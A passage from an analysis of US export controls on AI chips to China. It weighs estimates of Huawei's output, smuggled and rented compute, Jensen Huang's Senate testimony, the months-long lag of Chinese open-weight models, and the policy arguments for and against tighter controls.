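If these forecasts hold, the memory ban limits Huawei most now, and the controls on chipmaking machines will matter more by 2028. Smuggling wouldn't close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI modeled a case in which smugglers brought Huawei ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, and Huawei's output still reached only 11% of Nvidia's. That memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, or about $300 billion at the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 per unit, assuming a unit is a 36-gigabyte stack.

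Epoch AI gives a deliberately optimistic case for 2030 in which China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2026.

### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Most of the computing power that Chinese companies use comes from foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the supply as of about early 2026:

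| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four lower bounds to the sum of the four upper bounds. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a true 90% range would probably be narrower. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese models need, also came to roughly 2.8 million. A reader commented that a Chinese official had put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts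 inside China.

Chinese companies had access to about a seventh of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI put at about 20 million H100-equivalents. They were better placed to run models than that share suggests. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million imported H20s as 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the same chips match 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth.

Smuggling is hard to measure because estimates depend on how much of it nobody has noticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Two cases account for 89% of that:

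- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment says explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections found only about 86,000.

Epoch AI then allows for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that a quarter of all diversion is discovered, but it considers 10% to 80% plausible. It also estimates the black market inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, or 660,000 when combined, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk, whose figure is lower, assumes fewer of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips. A single new case can change such estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised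 its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Supermicro indictment.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the total. TechSpot describes Alibaba and ByteDance moving model training to data centres outside China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, arguing that data takes too long to travel between China and the foreign data centre. That objection looks wrong, because the chips exchange data mostly with one another during training, so the distance to China hardly matters once the training data is in place.

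*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began mapping these rentals in August 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. If BIS's November rule ended all of them, Huawei would need about 14 months at its 2026 rate to replace the lost computing power. But the rule still allows small rentals and licensed ones, and it covers only data centres outside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones.

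### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement.

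Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to examine some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

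Huang didn't say how many chips had reached China. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that the most important question and calls Huang's answers evasive. Citing the New York Times, McGuire also lists warning signs about Megaspeed. The company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company and about three weeks after BIS restricted sales to Chinese-owned companies worldwide. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. It reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

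The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but it gives no reason to prefer Epoch AI's estimate to ChinaTalk's.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was 93 days behind the best closed ones, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, on an index that combines many tests, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days before 3 December, which was 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November.

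Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, so three months probably understates Kimi's lag. American laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

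Even six months is a small lag for companies whose main domestic supplier makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The lag is small partly because one training run needs only a small share of a country's chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, would take 100,000 H100s about a month if it used 40% of their peak computing power. Those chips would provide less than 4% of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates for China. The shortage instead limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, how many laboratories can train large models and how many users they can serve.

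This may not last, because the computing power used for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. Two more years at that rate would raise the 100,000 H100s to 1.8 million, well over half of ChinaTalk's total for the whole country.

The lag is also weak evidence about Chinese chips, because about two-thirds of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from foreign chips. Just over half was smuggled or rented, so the controls on processors have never been tested without those two sources. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the November rule took effect, so models that Chinese companies train in 2027 will be a better test of the controls.

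American companies and agencies offer another explanation, distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes less computing power because the developer copies some of what others paid to discover. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes accusations from Anthropic and OpenAI and action by three US security agencies. Moonshot replied that K3's improvement came mainly from original architecture, such as a new attention design and optimiser. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after the American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This somewhat supports Moonshot's account, but the company could have collected answers before then, and a new architecture doesn't rule out distillation.

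Computing power can't explain the whole gap, because the best American open-weight model lags further behind than the best Chinese one. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind in December, although export controls don't limit Amazon's access to chips. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found it "surprising" that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead given their developers' larger computing budgets, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. He also thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. That would favour companies with enough chips to serve many people.

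Chinese companies report that the shortage is slowing them down. Tencent's Martin Lau said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China." An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that new Chinese models would arrive significantly more slowly and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries in South-East Asia. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang told Tao that the gap between the top Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", but that China might do as well or better at making practical AI affordable.

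### The case for tighter controls

McGuire argues that the controls work and should be stricter. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so chips are the one large American advantage. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimates that this would be 3.4 times Huawei's output for the year.

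The Institute for Progress says that every H200 made for China takes up wafers, memory or packaging that chipmakers could use for American customers. BIS's January 2026 rule required exporters to certify that this wouldn't happen, but that is hard to guarantee when those inputs are sold out.

The production figures strongly support McGuire's main claim, although his sources underestimated Huawei. He cited a US government estimate of 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025, and the highest outside estimate he cited for Huawei was 400,000. IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei cards, about the number in the scenario McGuire had called very aggressive. His conclusion still holds because even in that scenario Huawei would have only 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

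His explanation of Beijing's behaviour has held up less well. In December 2025 he thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 to get permission to buy better chips. But Beijing later held back 600,000 of the better H200s too, so protecting domestic chipmakers seems to be a goal in itself.

McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026. One would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban all sales of ASML's immersion DUV machines to China. SMIC would keep its existing machines but would find it much harder to add 7 nm capacity until Chinese immersion machines are good enough. McGuire also wants to close a gap that lets companies sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States without a licence.

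The military argument for the controls has much less public evidence. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows senators from both parties taking it for granted. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, says there that no one she has met wants China's military to use American AI against the United States. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) links China's more than 250 built or announced AI data centres to military modernisation, but that count doesn't show how much of their capacity the military uses.

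Controls on total supply are also a poor way to keep chips from a small user with high priority. A military project that needed 1,000 H100s would use less than 0.04% of China's estimated computing power. The controls could still limit military uses that need very large models or run at very large scale.

### The case that the controls help Huawei

Huang has been the best-known opponent of strict limits on chip sales. In his written statement, he says the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". But he also says America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, so he isn't asking for unlimited sales.

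Nvidia has lost business in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market for AI computing before the controls. IDC puts its share of the cards shipped in the first half of 2026 at 34%. China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Huawei now expects $12 billion a year from AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

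Nvidia's loss of developers may matter more than its lost revenue. Their work now improves CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips. Epoch AI thinks this could make the chips better in practice than their specifications suggest, although Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

But ending the controls on processors wouldn't necessarily restore Nvidia's sales in China, since Beijing has kept out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow. The lost sales also cost Nvidia less than they seem, as long as it can use the same wafers and memory to make chips for customers elsewhere.

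Huang's argument is also about processors, but the controls on memory and chipmaking machines are the ones that limit Huawei's output. Washington could, in principle, allow more processor sales to China and keep the other controls. Huawei would then have no more dies or memory than before, and its customers would have less reason to put up with CANN. However, Chinese AI models would improve almost immediately. The choice between McGuire's policy and Huang's therefore depends largely on whether one worries more about Chinese AI in the next few years or about Chinese chips in the 2030s.

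### What a delay is worth

Epoch AI's forecasts support the more limited claim that the controls delay Huawei's progress. Epoch says the controls have made that progress harder, slower and more expensive but haven't stopped it. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and doesn't rule out that Huawei will eventually catch up.

Chinese chips are several years behind, but Chinese models have so far lagged by only a few months. How much those months matter depends on how fast AI improves. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares making deals with China to strict enforcement and expects something in between. It treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as central to the debate. If that process speeds up, a laboratory with far more chips could quickly extend a short lead. If progress slows down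 instead, Chinese developers will have time to catch up despite having fewer chips.

The value also depends on what the leading country does with its lead. According to McGuire's article, the day before Huang testified, the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. If open-weight models gained the same abilities three or four months after closed ones, defenders would have only that long to prepare before anyone could download such a model. Large organisations usually need years to replace their encryption, so a lead that short would mainly help those that had already started.
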